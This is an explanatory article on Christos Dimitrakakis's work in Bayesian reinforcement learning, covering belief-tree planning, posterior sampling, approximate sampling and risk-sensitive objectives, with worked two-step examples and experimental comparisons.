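# Christos Dimitrakakis's work on Bayesian reinforcement learning and decision-making under uncertainty

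## The problem: acting in an environment one does not know

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn to act well without instructions for its task. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives numerical rewards that represent its designer's goals. Christos Dimitrakakis, a computer scientist at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland, has worked on this problem since the 2000s, largely from a Bayesian perspective. He and his co-authors represent the agent's uncertainty as a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and derive its behaviour from that distribution.

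The University of Neuchâtel's repository lists Dimitrakakis under its chair of data science, and he teaches the university's master's course *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. He previously worked at EPFL in Lausanne, and has also been a senior researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and a part-time professor (Professor II) at the University of Oslo. According to the bibliography dblp, his main co-authors on Bayesian reinforcement learning include Hannes Eriksson, Divya Grover, Emilio Jorge, Debabrota Basu, Nikolaos Tziortziotis and Thomas Kleine Buening. He and Ronald Ortner of the University of Leoben wrote a graduate textbook, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning* (Springer, 2022), which his students had read in draft for years.

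Dimitrakakis and Ortner's textbook introduces the central difficulty with a choice between restaurants on holiday. A visitor has found one that is usually satisfactory, and a website recommends another that could be much better or much worse. On the last evening, the familiar restaurant is probably the sensible choice. Early in a long stay, the new one is worth trying, because a bad meal spoils one evening, while finding a better restaurant improves all the evenings that remain. This is the exploration–exploitation trade-off, which arises whenever an agent's actions determine what it learns.

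### Environments, policies and beliefs

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), written μ. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state and action. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its example. The state is what the shop knows about a customer, including the contents of the basket. The action is the product the shop suggests next. The customer's response leads to a new state, and the profit at checkout is the reward.

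A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while an adaptive policy may use the whole history of states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode of T steps, and U(π, μ) is the average return of policy π in environment μ. If the agent knows μ, finding the best policy is a planning problem, and some memoryless policy is always optimal. The average return of the best policy is U⋆(μ).

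When the environment μ is unknown, the instruction "maximise the return" no longer determines a policy. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "ill-posed". U(π, μ) depends on both the policy π, which the agent chooses, and the environment μ, which it does not control. A policy that is excellent in one environment may be poor in another, so in general no single policy is best in every environment, and the instruction does not specify how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another.

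A belief supplies the missing weights. It is a probability distribution β over the possible environments, and it turns the return of each policy into a single number:

U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ (an integral replaces it when there are infinitely many). Policies now have a definite ranking. The one with the highest value is the Bayes-optimal policy for β, and its value is U⋆(β). None of this requires that someone drew the environment by lottery. There may be one true environment, fixed from the start, with β expressing how strongly the agent believes in each candidate.

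The agent updates its belief each time it takes an action and sees a reward and a next state. Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight of each environment by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The belief before any data is called the prior, and the updated belief is called the posterior. Dimitrakakis and Ortner show that the agent can usually ignore its own policy in this calculation, because the policy's probability of choosing the action is the same in every candidate environment and therefore cancels.

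Because the agent will know more later, the Bayes-optimal policy is generally adaptive. It specifies what the agent would do after each possible observation, so computing it accounts for the value of gathering information without a separate exploration bonus.

### A two-step example

For example, suppose an agent acts twice, each time choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 if the environment is G (good) and 0 if it is B (bad). The agent assigns probability p to being in G.

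Playing safe twice earns 1.2 in either environment. The alternative is to try the risky action first and then follow the evidence. In G the first try pays 1, the agent now knows where it is, and it takes the risky action again for a total of 2. In B the first try pays nothing and the agent retreats to the safe action, for a total of 0.6. On average this plan earns

2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 1.4p.

No other plan does better than these two. Taking the risky action twice regardless of the result earns 2p, and taking it only at the second step earns 0.6 + p, since the safe action reveals nothing in the meantime. Neither amount is ever more than 0.6 + 1.4p.

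Exploring is therefore better than playing safe when 0.6 + 1.4p exceeds 1.2, that is, when p is above 3/7 (about 0.43). An agent that looked only one step ahead would refuse the risky action for any p below 0.6, so its choice would differ from that of an agent planning both steps when p is between 3/7 and 0.6. At p = 0.5, for instance, the risky action yields 0.5 on average at the first step, 0.1 less than the safe action. But trying it lets the agent choose correctly at the second step, which raises the average reward there by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.8 (half the time 1, half the time 0.6).

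As in the restaurant argument, the information is useful for longer when there are more steps. The same calculation for T steps gives a threshold of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4T), which is 0.6 for one step, 3/7 for two and about 0.13 for ten.

Dimitrakakis and Ortner analyze a similar case in their textbook, with two environments and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse. A policy that ignores its history can do no better than repeat the action more likely to be rewarded, which earns 1 on average over two steps if the environments are equally likely. An adaptive policy can identify the environment from the first reward, whether it is 0 or 1, and earns 1.5 on average. Both actions are equally informative, so the agent gives up no reward to learn. In the example above, the agent learns nothing from the safe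 action, so it has to give up a certain reward to find out more.

### Regret and the price of not knowing

Regret measures how much less return an agent gets than the best policy for the environment it is actually in: R(π, μ) = U⋆(μ) − U(π, μ). The best return is 2 in G and 1.2 in B, so playing safe twice has a regret of 0.8 in G and none in B, while exploring has none in G and 0.6 in B. Bayesian regret averages these figures according to the belief, giving 0.8p for playing safe and 0.6(1 − p) for exploring. The two are equal at p = 3/7, the same threshold as before, because the average of U⋆(μ) under the belief does not depend on what the agent does. The policy with the highest expected return therefore also has the lowest Bayesian regret.

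Regret also allows an approach that doesn't use a belief. Dimitrakakis (2009) contrasts Bayesian planning, which gets closer to the optimum with more computing time, with relatively simple algorithms that guarantee small regret and need no prior. His own work draws on both traditions, though the belief is common to most of it.

For every policy π and every belief β, three quantities stand in a fixed order:

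U(π, β) ≤ U⋆(β) ≤ Σ β(μ) U⋆(μ).

The left term is the value of any policy chosen without regard to the belief, the middle term is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy, and the right term is the value of an oracle that knows the true environment before acting. The first inequality holds because the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the best for β. The second holds because the oracle can use a different policy in each environment, whereas the agent must use one policy for all of them, even if that policy adapts along the way. At p = 0.5, with playing safe as the fixed policy, the three values are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6.

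The Bayes-optimal agent falls 0.3 short of the oracle because it does not know which environment it is in. Half the time it wastes its first step in B and loses 0.6, and no policy can lose less than 0.3 on average. The safe policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.4, of which 0.3 is this unavoidable loss and 0.1 comes from failing to explore. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret always splits in this way.

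| Belief in G (p) | Safe twice | Risky first, then follow the evidence | Bayes-optimal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 3/7 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each policy's expected return is an average weighted by p and 1 − p, so its graph against p is a straight line. The Bayes-optimal value at each p is the highest of these lines. It is flat at 1.2 up to p = 3/7, then rises. A maximum of straight lines can bend only upwards, so the Bayes-optimal value is convex in the belief. The oracle's value is the straight line that joins the two ends of this curve.

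Convexity here means that a free hint can never lower the expected return of an agent that uses it optimally. For example, if a hint received before acting moves an agent's belief from p = 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the agent's expected return rises from 1.3 to 1.46, the average of 1.2 and 1.72.

The curve's shape is also useful for computation. Dimitrakakis and Ortner explain that the value of any policy is a lower bound on the curve, and that a straight line between two known points on the curve is an upper bound for the beliefs in between. These bounds let one approximate the Bayes-optimal value without first finding the Bayes-optimal policy.

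### Ignorance and randomness

In the example, the agent's uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which environment is the true one, and trying the risky action once removes it. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the environment is known. Dimitrakakis and Ortner open their textbook with much the same distinction under other names. They use "classical" probability to describe truly random events, such as which of two slits a particle passes through, and "subjective" probability to describe a degree of belief that some possible world is the real one.

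The two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same forecast but call for different actions. In a version of the example with only one environment, the risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability p at each step, independently of what happened before, and the agent knows this. At p = 0.5, the forecast for the first try is still an even chance of 1 or 0, but the agent learns nothing from trying. Taking the risky action once and the safe one once gives a total reward of 1.1 on average, less than the 1.2 from playing safe, and the threshold for taking the risky action is p = 0.6 however many steps remain. Only epistemic uncertainty makes exploration worthwhile, so an agent that merges the two kinds into one overall probability of success cannot tell when to explore.

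Most environments involve both uncertainty about which environment the agent is in and randomness in the outcomes. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in G and 0.1 in B. If the agent's belief in G starts at p = 0.5, one success raises it to 0.9, and a failure on the next try brings it back to 0.5. With repeated tries the agent will eventually learn which environment it is in, but even when it is certain of G, the action will still fail one time in ten. What counts as randomness depends partly on the model. Dimitrakakis and Ortner regard a coin toss as a deterministic process that only looks random because its outcome is hard to predict, and they treat it as random because that is usually the best approximation available.

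### Where the approach runs into trouble

Averaging over a belief makes the problem well defined, but it can still be very hard to solve. An adaptive policy must choose an action after every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the noisy version of the example, each step leaves one of three records (safe, risky with success, risky with failure), which makes 19,683 possible histories before the tenth decision and more than a billion before the twentieth. Many of these histories lead to the same belief, so the agent can treat them alike, but this helps much less in larger environments. In *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, Dimitrakakis (2011) describes exact calculation as intractable even in most special cases of interest. His algorithms therefore approximate, for example by searching part of the tree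 of future beliefs or by drawing one environment from the belief and acting as if it were the true one.

The average can also hide a risk. At p = 0.5, exploring yields 1.3 on average, but the actual result is either 2 or 0.6, while playing safe guarantees 1.2. The average is taken over environments and the agent meets only one of them, so someone for whom 0.6 would be unacceptable has good reason to reject the Bayes-optimal policy. Dimitrakakis and Eriksson later studied agents that are averse to this risk.

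Someone also has to choose the prior. Dimitrakakis and Ortner warn that the choice of candidate environments and of the prior over them is in effect part of the problem's formulation and can "severely influence the solution". In the two-step example, an agent that starts at p = 0.45 explores and one that starts at 0.40 does not. The second agent never finds out whether it was wrong, because the safe action produces no data that could correct its belief. If the environment is G, it forgoes 0.8. Bayes' rule also cannot correct an omission, since an environment with a prior weight of zero keeps that weight whatever the agent observes. Dimitrakakis and Ortner say one can either state a subjective prior and accept its consequences or look for a prior with good worst-case guarantees. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the second approach.

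## Planning and exploring with a belief

An agent that knows its environment can plan backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future return. The same procedure works in an unknown environment if the agent plans over pairs of a state and a belief. These pairs form the belief tree.

### The belief tree

The root of the tree holds the agent's current state s and belief β. Each action can produce several observations, each consisting of a reward and a next state, and each observation leads to one new node. That node holds the next state s′ and the belief β′ that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. The old belief also supplies the probability of each branch, by averaging the observation's probability over the candidate environments. The result is an ordinary decision problem with a very large number of states, which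 researchers call a Bayes-adaptive MDP. With n steps left, the value of a node is

V_n(s, β) = max over actions of E[r + V_{n−1}(s′, β′)],

where E averages over the possible rewards r and next states.

In the two-step example at p = 0.5, the safe action gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves the belief at 0.5. The risky action leads to a belief of 1 or 0, each with probability one half. With one step left, the beliefs 0.5, 1 and 0 are worth 0.6, 1 and 0.6. Over the two steps, the safe action is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the risky action is worth half of (1 + 1) plus half of (0 + 0.6), which is 1.3. The calculation needs no exploration bonus, because the tree already includes the choices the agent makes after learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver first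 brakes a few times to test the track, although this loses time in the first episode.

The difficulty is that the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, because each node has one child for every combination of action, next state and reward. If observations are continuous, a single node has infinitely many children.

### Searching only part of the tree

In his early work, Dimitrakakis looked for ways to leave most of the tree unexplored. In *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2008), he put an upper and a lower bound on the value of each leaf of a partly grown tree. The upper bound is the oracle's value, which the agent estimates by drawing environments from the leaf's belief, solving each one and averaging the results. For the lower bound, the agent averages the transition probabilities and rewards into a "mean" environment, finds the best policy for it, and evaluates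 that policy in the sampled environments. Backing up these bounds gives a range for the value of each action at the root. The search can stop once one action's lower bound is at least as high as every other action's upper bound.

In the running example at p = 0.8, looking one step ahead shows that the risky action is worth exactly 1.72. After the safe action the belief is still 0.8, and even an oracle would earn only 0.92 on average at the last step. The safe action is therefore worth at most 0.6 + 0.92 = 1.52, so the agent can discard it without looking further. At p = 0.5 the risky action is worth 1.3 and the safe one between 1.2 and 1.4, so the agent has to expand the safe branch as well.

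Dimitrakakis pointed out that choosing which leaf to expand next is itself an exploration problem. He proposed five rules, which picked the oldest leaf, a random leaf, or the leaf with the highest lower bound, the highest single sample of the upper bound or the highest average upper bound. His experiments used bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown success rates and the state never changes. With two actions and 20,000 steps, the lower-bound rule never improved after its first expansion, because the expansions it chose left the lower bounds unchanged. The results, which Dimitrakakis called preliminary, agreed with earlier work on a related problem, where expanding by upper bounds appeared to work best.

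He then analysed how much computation such searches need in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2010). Future rewards are discounted, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, cutting the tree off at depth k leaves an error of at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). A search that expands every branch to the same depth must go deep enough to make this error small, and the number of nodes it expands grows exponentially with that depth. For γ = 0.95, where the largest possible return is 20, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes 59 levels, or about 10⁵⁹ leaves with ten children per node. Depth is the main obstacle, since using sampled bounds instead of exact ones adds only a logarithmic factor.

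In each round, stochastic branch and bound draws one more sample of the upper bound at every leaf of the tree and expands the leaf with the highest average. A poor branch stops growing when its upper bound falls below that of a better one. If a branch is worse than the best by Δ, the search must still follow it to a depth of about log(Δ(1 − γ))/log γ. Dimitrakakis proved that beyond that depth, the probability that the branch keeps growing falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on Δ². A second version reuses samples from the deeper half of each path, and the probability then falls with the square of the extra depth, at a rate that no longer depends on Δ. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how many branches are nearly optimal, but near ties still require a lot of it. Dimitrakakis left practical performance to future work.

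It also pointed out that beliefs change more slowly as data accumulate, so the mean environment deep in the tree resembles the one higher up. For an undiscounted problem of T steps searched to depth k, this reduces the error bound from T − k to T − k(1 + ln(T/k)). With T = 100 and k = 10, the bound falls from 90 to about 67. The improvement is modest, but the slow change in beliefs suggests a different shortcut, which is to plan as if the belief would not change at all.

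### One policy for many environments

Dimitrakakis took this shortcut in his 2011 paper on tight lower bounds. Since the value of any policy is a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value, he looked for a good memoryless policy, which is much easier to compute than an adaptive one. His algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps a separate table of future values for each candidate environment. In each state, it calculates what every action would earn in each environment, averages each action's values across environments, weighted by the belief, and picks the action with the highest average. It then records that action's value in each environment's table, even where another action would have been better.

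The separate tables avoid an error caused by planning in the mean environment. Suppose a reward of 1 requires an action to succeed twice in a row, and the action always succeeds in one environment and never in the other. If the two environments are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5. In the mean environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the expected reward comes out as only 0.25. In a comparison with eight environments, Dimitrakakis found that his lower bound was much tighter than the mean-environment policy's when the belief was spread out. The two bounds coincided when the belief was concentrated on one environment.

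The computation required grows only linearly with the number of environments. When there are infinitely many, the agent samples some from its belief. If the belief changes by at most ε during the planning period, the policy's loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy is at most ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward. For γ = 0.95, this bound is 400ε times the largest reward. The largest possible return is 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05.

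In the running example, the belief can jump from 0.5 to 0 or 1 in one step, so the shortcut fails. The best memoryless policy chooses the safe action twice and earns 1.2, less than the Bayes-optimal 1.3, because its second action cannot depend on the first reward.

An agent that uses this method still learns, because it regularly draws new environments from its updated belief and computes a new policy. In the example, it takes the risky action if more than 60% of the sampled environments are G. At p = 0.5, this happens 50% of the time with one sample, 36% with eight and 23% with sixteen. More samples give a better estimate of the average and less accidental exploration.

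The 2011 experiments showed a similar pattern on Chain, a standard test with five states in a row and a large reward at the far end. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that planned in the mean environment earned an average total reward of 3,287, but it often got stuck with a poor policy. An agent that used one sampled environment, which amounts to posterior sampling, earned 3,166 because it explored too much. With eight samples the agent earned 3,358, and with sixteen it earned 3,376. Fewer than 1% of the runs with eight or sixteen samples got stuck.

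Two years later, *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis, 2013) used upper bounds to choose actions. For each action, the agent calculates the return from taking it and then acting optimally in each sampled environment, and it chooses the action with the highest average. The estimate is optimistic because it treats the environment as known from the next step onwards, whichever action the agent takes. This kind of optimism need not encourage exploration, because the agent has no reason to give up reward for information it is assumed to get anyway. In the running example at p = 0.5, the risky action scores 1.3 and the safe one 1.4, so with many samples the agent chooses the safe one. The threshold is again 60% of the samples, as for the memoryless policy.

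In Dimitrakakis's experiments, too, the optimistic and memoryless methods were usually tied for best. On River Swim, another small exploration test, they scored 628 and 625, while UCRL, a well-known algorithm that needs no prior, scored 314. A third method sampled one environment at a time and used it to make small corrections to its value estimates, without fully solving the environment. It scored 602 and took 69 seconds of computing time, against 2,329 for the optimistic method. The optimistic and memoryless methods always did significantly worse with one sample than with several.

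### Deep, sparse sampling

Neither of these methods plans how to use future information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2020) returns to the tree and keeps the computation manageable by making each branch a policy that runs for several steps. Earlier sparse-sampling methods branch at every step, although they limit the number of outcomes considered after each action. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that the number of samples these earlier methods need does not depend on the number of states.

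Deep, sparse sampling draws N environments from the belief at each node and computes a good policy for each environment. It simulates every policy M times for K steps, updating the belief as it goes, and then repeats this from each node it reaches. It averages the simulated returns and selects the best policy at the root. Planning T steps ahead takes on the order of (NM)^(T/K) simulations, compared with (AM)^T for ordinary sparse sampling with A actions. With A = N = 4, M = 2, T = 20 and K = 10, the number falls from about 10¹⁸ to 64.

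The drawback is that the agent cannot change its plan within a block of K steps. In the running example, the candidate policies are "always risky" and "always safe". With K = 1 and both candidates available, the agent can try the risky action, update its belief and switch, which gives the correct value of 1.3. With K = 2, it can only compare the value of "always risky", 1.0, with that of "always safe", 1.2, so it chooses the safe action.

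Grover and colleagues prove a bound on the loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, with one term for keeping policies fixed, one for considering only policies that are optimal in some sampled environment, and one for sampling error. The proof assumes that the belief settles as planning goes deeper, and that the agent does not give high weight to two very different environments. Only the sampling error shrinks as N grows. The second term is 2(KC + γᴷ)/(1 − γ), where C measures how far the belief is spread over dissimilar environments. Since the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), the bound is uninformative unless KC is below one half. The belief in the running example, which is split evenly between two opposite environments, is too uncertain to meet this condition.

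The experiments compared the planner with three older ones, of which BAMCP was the strongest on larger tasks. Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced BAMCP in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). It draws one environment at the root for each simulation and does not update the belief during that simulation. The table shows the average total reward over 100 runs, with the computing time per run in brackets.

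| Task | Deep, sparse sampling | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (5 states) | 370.1 (2.7 s) | 267.6 (0.6 s) | 340.6 (6.3 s) | 351.5 (0.01 s) |
| Double loop (9 states) | 380.6 (1.7 s) | 309.3 (1.3 s) | 368.0 (2.3 s) | 371.1 (0.01 s) |
| 5 × 5 grid | 79.0 (5.7 s) | 73.9 (172 s) | 44.9 (54 s) | 47.5 (0.3 s) |
| 10 × 10 grid | 50.9 (142 s) | 37.1 (316 s) | 8.6 (over 2,000 s) | 13.3 (301 s) |
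| Maze (264 states) | 945.0 (1,532 s) | 738.2 (1,789 s) | 225.0 (3,559 s) | 513.3 (3,696 s) |

Deep, sparse sampling earned the most reward on every task and was also the fastest on the two largest. The problems were small even at the time. The best settings used very shallow trees, and in the maze and the smaller grid the tuned planner looked ahead only one block of steps (100 in the maze, 25 in the grid). It therefore compared sampled policies without planning to switch between them, although it replanned after every real step. Its advantage on those two tasks cannot have come from looking deep into the belief tree.

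### The case for posterior sampling

Since comparing a few sampled policies works so well, an agent may not need to build a tree at all. Posterior sampling works without one. At the start of each episode, it draws one environment from the belief, solves it as if it were the true one, follows the resulting policy and updates the belief. It explores because the draws vary for as long as the agent is uncertain.

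The running example shows the drawback of this simplicity. At p = 0.5, the agent plays the risky action twice if it draws G and the safe one twice if it draws B. Its average return in a single episode is 1.1, less than it would get by always playing safe. If it faces the same environment for many episodes, it soon tries the risky action and learns whether the environment is G or B. Its total Bayesian regret then levels off at 1.0. The total is 0.3 for an agent that explores on the first step and immediately acts on the result.

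Posterior sampling also never takes an action that is useful only for its information. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of −5 each time in B, and a third action, the test, gives no reward but reveals which environment is the real one. Over ten steps at p = 0.5, testing first earns 7.2 on average, always taking the safe action earns 6, and trying the risky action first earns 5.2. The test is not the best action in either environment, so posterior sampling never chooses it.

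Over many episodes, though, the theory strongly favours posterior sampling. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that its Bayesian regret over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, grows no faster than √(SAH³K) for any prior, up to logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with K. No algorithm can guarantee a slower rate for every prior. The proof relies on the sampled environment and the true one having the same distribution, given the data so far. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the Bayesian regret is the expected gap between the policy's return in the sampled environment and its return in the true one. This gap shrinks as the agent collects data about the transitions and rewards it encounters.

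Tree planning therefore cannot improve on this rate for every prior, but it can still lose less in short interactions or under a particular prior, as in the example. The second term in Goo and Hong's bound is of order S²AH². With ten states, four actions and ten-step episodes, the main term exceeds it only after about 40,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their result also assumes that the agent can sample exactly from its posterior and solve the sampled environment exactly.

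### When exact sampling is impossible

Exact sampling is feasible only for fairly simple models, and an approximation whose error never shrinks can make regret grow in proportion to time. In *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024), Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu studied how accurate the samples have to be. Their algorithm, LaPSRL, uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters towards values with higher posterior probability and adds random noise. The noise keeps the parameters from settling at a peak of the posterior, so their final values are approximately a random draw from it.

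Langevin sampling can fail if the posterior has separate regions of high probability with almost no probability between them, because the sampler may get stuck in one. An isoperimetric condition rules out such bottlenecks by relating the size of a region's boundary to its volume. Jorge and colleagues use a version called the log-Sobolev inequality, whose constant α is larger when the distribution is more concentrated and easier to sample. Earlier regret guarantees for Langevin methods required linear models or posteriors with a single peak. The log-Sobolev condition also allows several peaks if they overlap enough.

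They prove that exact posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of order T^0.75 over T steps if the distribution of the data satisfies the condition, the prior gives enough weight to environments near the true one, and the likelihood is smooth enough. If the posterior satisfies the condition with an α that grows in proportion to the amount of data, and values and rewards also vary smoothly, the regret is of order √(dHT), where d is the dimension of the state. For example, for a Gaussian posterior with known noise variance σ² and prior variance σ₀², α is 1/σ₀² + n/σ² after n observations.

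LaPSRL keeps the √(dHT) rate by making its samples more accurate over time. In episode l it allows an error proportional to 1/l, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and the true posterior. Each episode's extra regret is proportional to the square root of this error, so the total grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The number of gradient evaluations per episode grows more slowly than the square of T. Jorge and colleagues show that α grows fast enough for log-concave posteriors, which include Gaussians, and for overlapping mixtures of them. They conjecture that it does so more generally.

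In experiments, LaPSRL performed similarly to exact posterior sampling on a two-action bandit. It learned to balance a pole on a cart faster than a posterior-sampling baseline, but the two used different priors, which may explain the gap. On Reacher, a simulated arm-control task, it used a neural network and learned faster than TD3 and PPO, two standard deep-learning methods. The theory may not cover the Reacher experiment, because the network's posterior is not guaranteed to satisfy the log-Sobolev condition.

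Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, also avoid the tree, by planning in the mean environment with a modified reward. Fixing the belief during planning removes the value of information, so they add an incentive to explore. The usual method adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, which can mislead the agent when that estimate is unreliable. EUBRL instead replaces part of the estimated reward with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and replaces less of it as the agent learns. Ma and Lee prove that its regret is close to the best achievable rate for a broad class of priors.

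Work on planning over beliefs also continues, with learned approximations instead of exact calculations. *VariBASed* (2026) combines this planning with neural networks that approximate the belief, the environment and the policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies it to a different goal, maximising the probability of meeting a formal requirement, such as reaching a target while always avoiding certain states.

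## Guarding against the risk that the model is wrong

The methods described so far aim for a high average return under the belief, even if that means risking a poor result, such as a return of 0.6 instead of a certain 1.2 in the running example. Avoiding such results requires a different objective, and the right one depends on the kind of uncertainty the agent should guard against.

### Where to apply the utility function

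A common way to model risk aversion is with a utility function, a curved function U applied to the return. If U is concave, a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it, so the agent prefers a certain return to a gamble with the same average. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using such a function:

- aleatory: Σ β(μ) E[U(return) | μ, π]
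- epistemic: Σ β(μ) U(E[return | μ, π])

The aleatory objective applies U to the return itself, while the epistemic objective applies it to the expected return in each environment. Suppose the agent knows its environment, and a plan there has an equal chance of returning 2 or 0.6. Under the epistemic objective, the plan is as good as a guaranteed return of 1.3, because the agent has no doubt about the model. Under the aleatory objective, a risk-averse agent values the plan at less than 1.3.

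Eriksson and Dimitrakakis prefer the epistemic objective for applications such as autonomous driving. They argue that these systems are nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty comes from a lack of information about the environment. This is a good reason to take model uncertainty seriously, but a weaker reason to choose the epistemic objective over the other one. If every candidate environment is fully deterministic, as in the running example, the return always equals its expected value and the two objectives are the same. They differ only when some randomness remains, and the epistemic objective then leaves out the risk from that randomness, which more data could not reduce.

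For U they use an exponential function. Taking a logarithm afterwards puts the result back into units of return:

J(π) = (1/λ) log ∫ exp(λ E[return | μ, π]) dβ(μ).

A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. As λ approaches zero, J approaches the ordinary expected return. For small λ, it is roughly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance of the expected return across environments. (The paper writes β for λ. Its first statement of the epistemic objective also misprints the inner average as one over the whole belief, which a later formula corrects.)

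### What caution costs

At p = 0.5 and λ = −1, exploring in the two-step example is worth

−log(0.5e⁻² + 0.5e⁻⁰·⁶) ≈ 1.07.

Playing safe is still worth 1.2, so the cautious agent does not explore. It would explore only if p were above about 0.60, compared with 0.43 for a risk-neutral agent.

A longer horizon lowers the threshold much less for a risk-averse agent than for a risk-neutral one. With ten steps, the risk-neutral threshold falls to 0.13, but the threshold for λ = −1 falls only to 0.46, and it never drops below 0.45 however many steps remain. The gain from discovering that the environment is G grows with every step, but the exponential utility is almost flat at high returns, so the extra gain hardly counts, while the 0.6 that the agent risks losing in B still counts in full.

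The cautious agent, like one with too pessimistic a prior, never gets the data that would show its caution is unnecessary, no matter how many times the episode repeats. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude that risk aversion reduces exploration, and that a risk-averse agent explores only when it expects to gain much more from doing so.

### Two algorithms and their results

Their first algorithm, a form of backward induction, is Dimitrakakis's memoryless planner from 2011 with one change. It applies U to each environment's value before averaging, then chooses the action with the highest average utility. Like the original, it cannot take future learning into account when planning.

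The other algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural-network policy by gradient ascent, so it can handle continuous states. The gradient of J is a weighted average of the ordinary policy gradients in the sampled environments, with weights proportional to exp(λ E[return | μ, π]). When λ is negative, environments where the current policy does badly get more weight. For the exploring policy at p = 0.5 and λ = −1, the weights are about 20% for G and 80% for B, as if the agent held a much more pessimistic belief. The algorithm estimates each expected return from simulated episodes, and it needs enough of them per environment because the exponential of a single noisy return would bring aleatory risk back into the weights.

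Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested the backward-induction algorithm on a gridworld in which stepping into water ends the episode with a reward of −10. To keep the agent uncertain, they added a second, almost identical grid with the goal elsewhere. Over about 100 runs, risk-seeking agents had higher regret. Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in how often they fell into the water, so the experiment shows little benefit from caution. This may be because even the risk-neutral version of this planner does not give up reward to gain information.

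They tested the gradient algorithm on an option-pricing problem. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent either takes an option at its current value or pays a small cost to wait while the value roughly doubles or halves. The agents with λ = −0.01 and λ = −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary policy-gradient agent, while the one with λ = −0.001 was overly cautious. In theory, the agent with λ = −0.001 should be the least cautious of the three because it is the closest to risk neutrality, so the result may reflect noise in the optimisation more than attitudes to risk. They name high variance and slow computation as the algorithm's main problems.

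An agent that maximised conditional value at risk (CVaR) was also too cautious. CVaR is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases, which here are environments, each represented by its expected return. In the running example at p = 0.5, the worst half of cases is B, so exploring scores 0.6 when α = 0.5. The agent explores only if α is at least 0.875.

### One risk measure inside another

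An agent on a real road faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. *SENTINEL* (2021), by Eriksson, Basu, Mina Alibeigi and Dimitrakakis, combines them in a measure called composite risk. The agent first computes a risk measure, such as CVaR, of the return within each environment. It then applies a second risk measure to the resulting values under its belief over environments.

Both measures must be coherent, which for returns means that they satisfy four conditions:

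- A return that is never lower than another gets a score at least as high.
- Doubling the return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Adding a fixed amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
- The score of two combined returns is at least the sum of their separate scores, so diversification never counts as a harm.

CVaR meets all four conditions, but variance does not, because doubling a return quadruples its variance. Eriksson and colleagues prove that nesting one coherent measure in another gives a coherent measure. They show that each condition holds for the inner measure and then for the outer one. For example, adding a fixed bonus to the return shifts the inner measure by that amount, which shifts the outer measure by the same amount.

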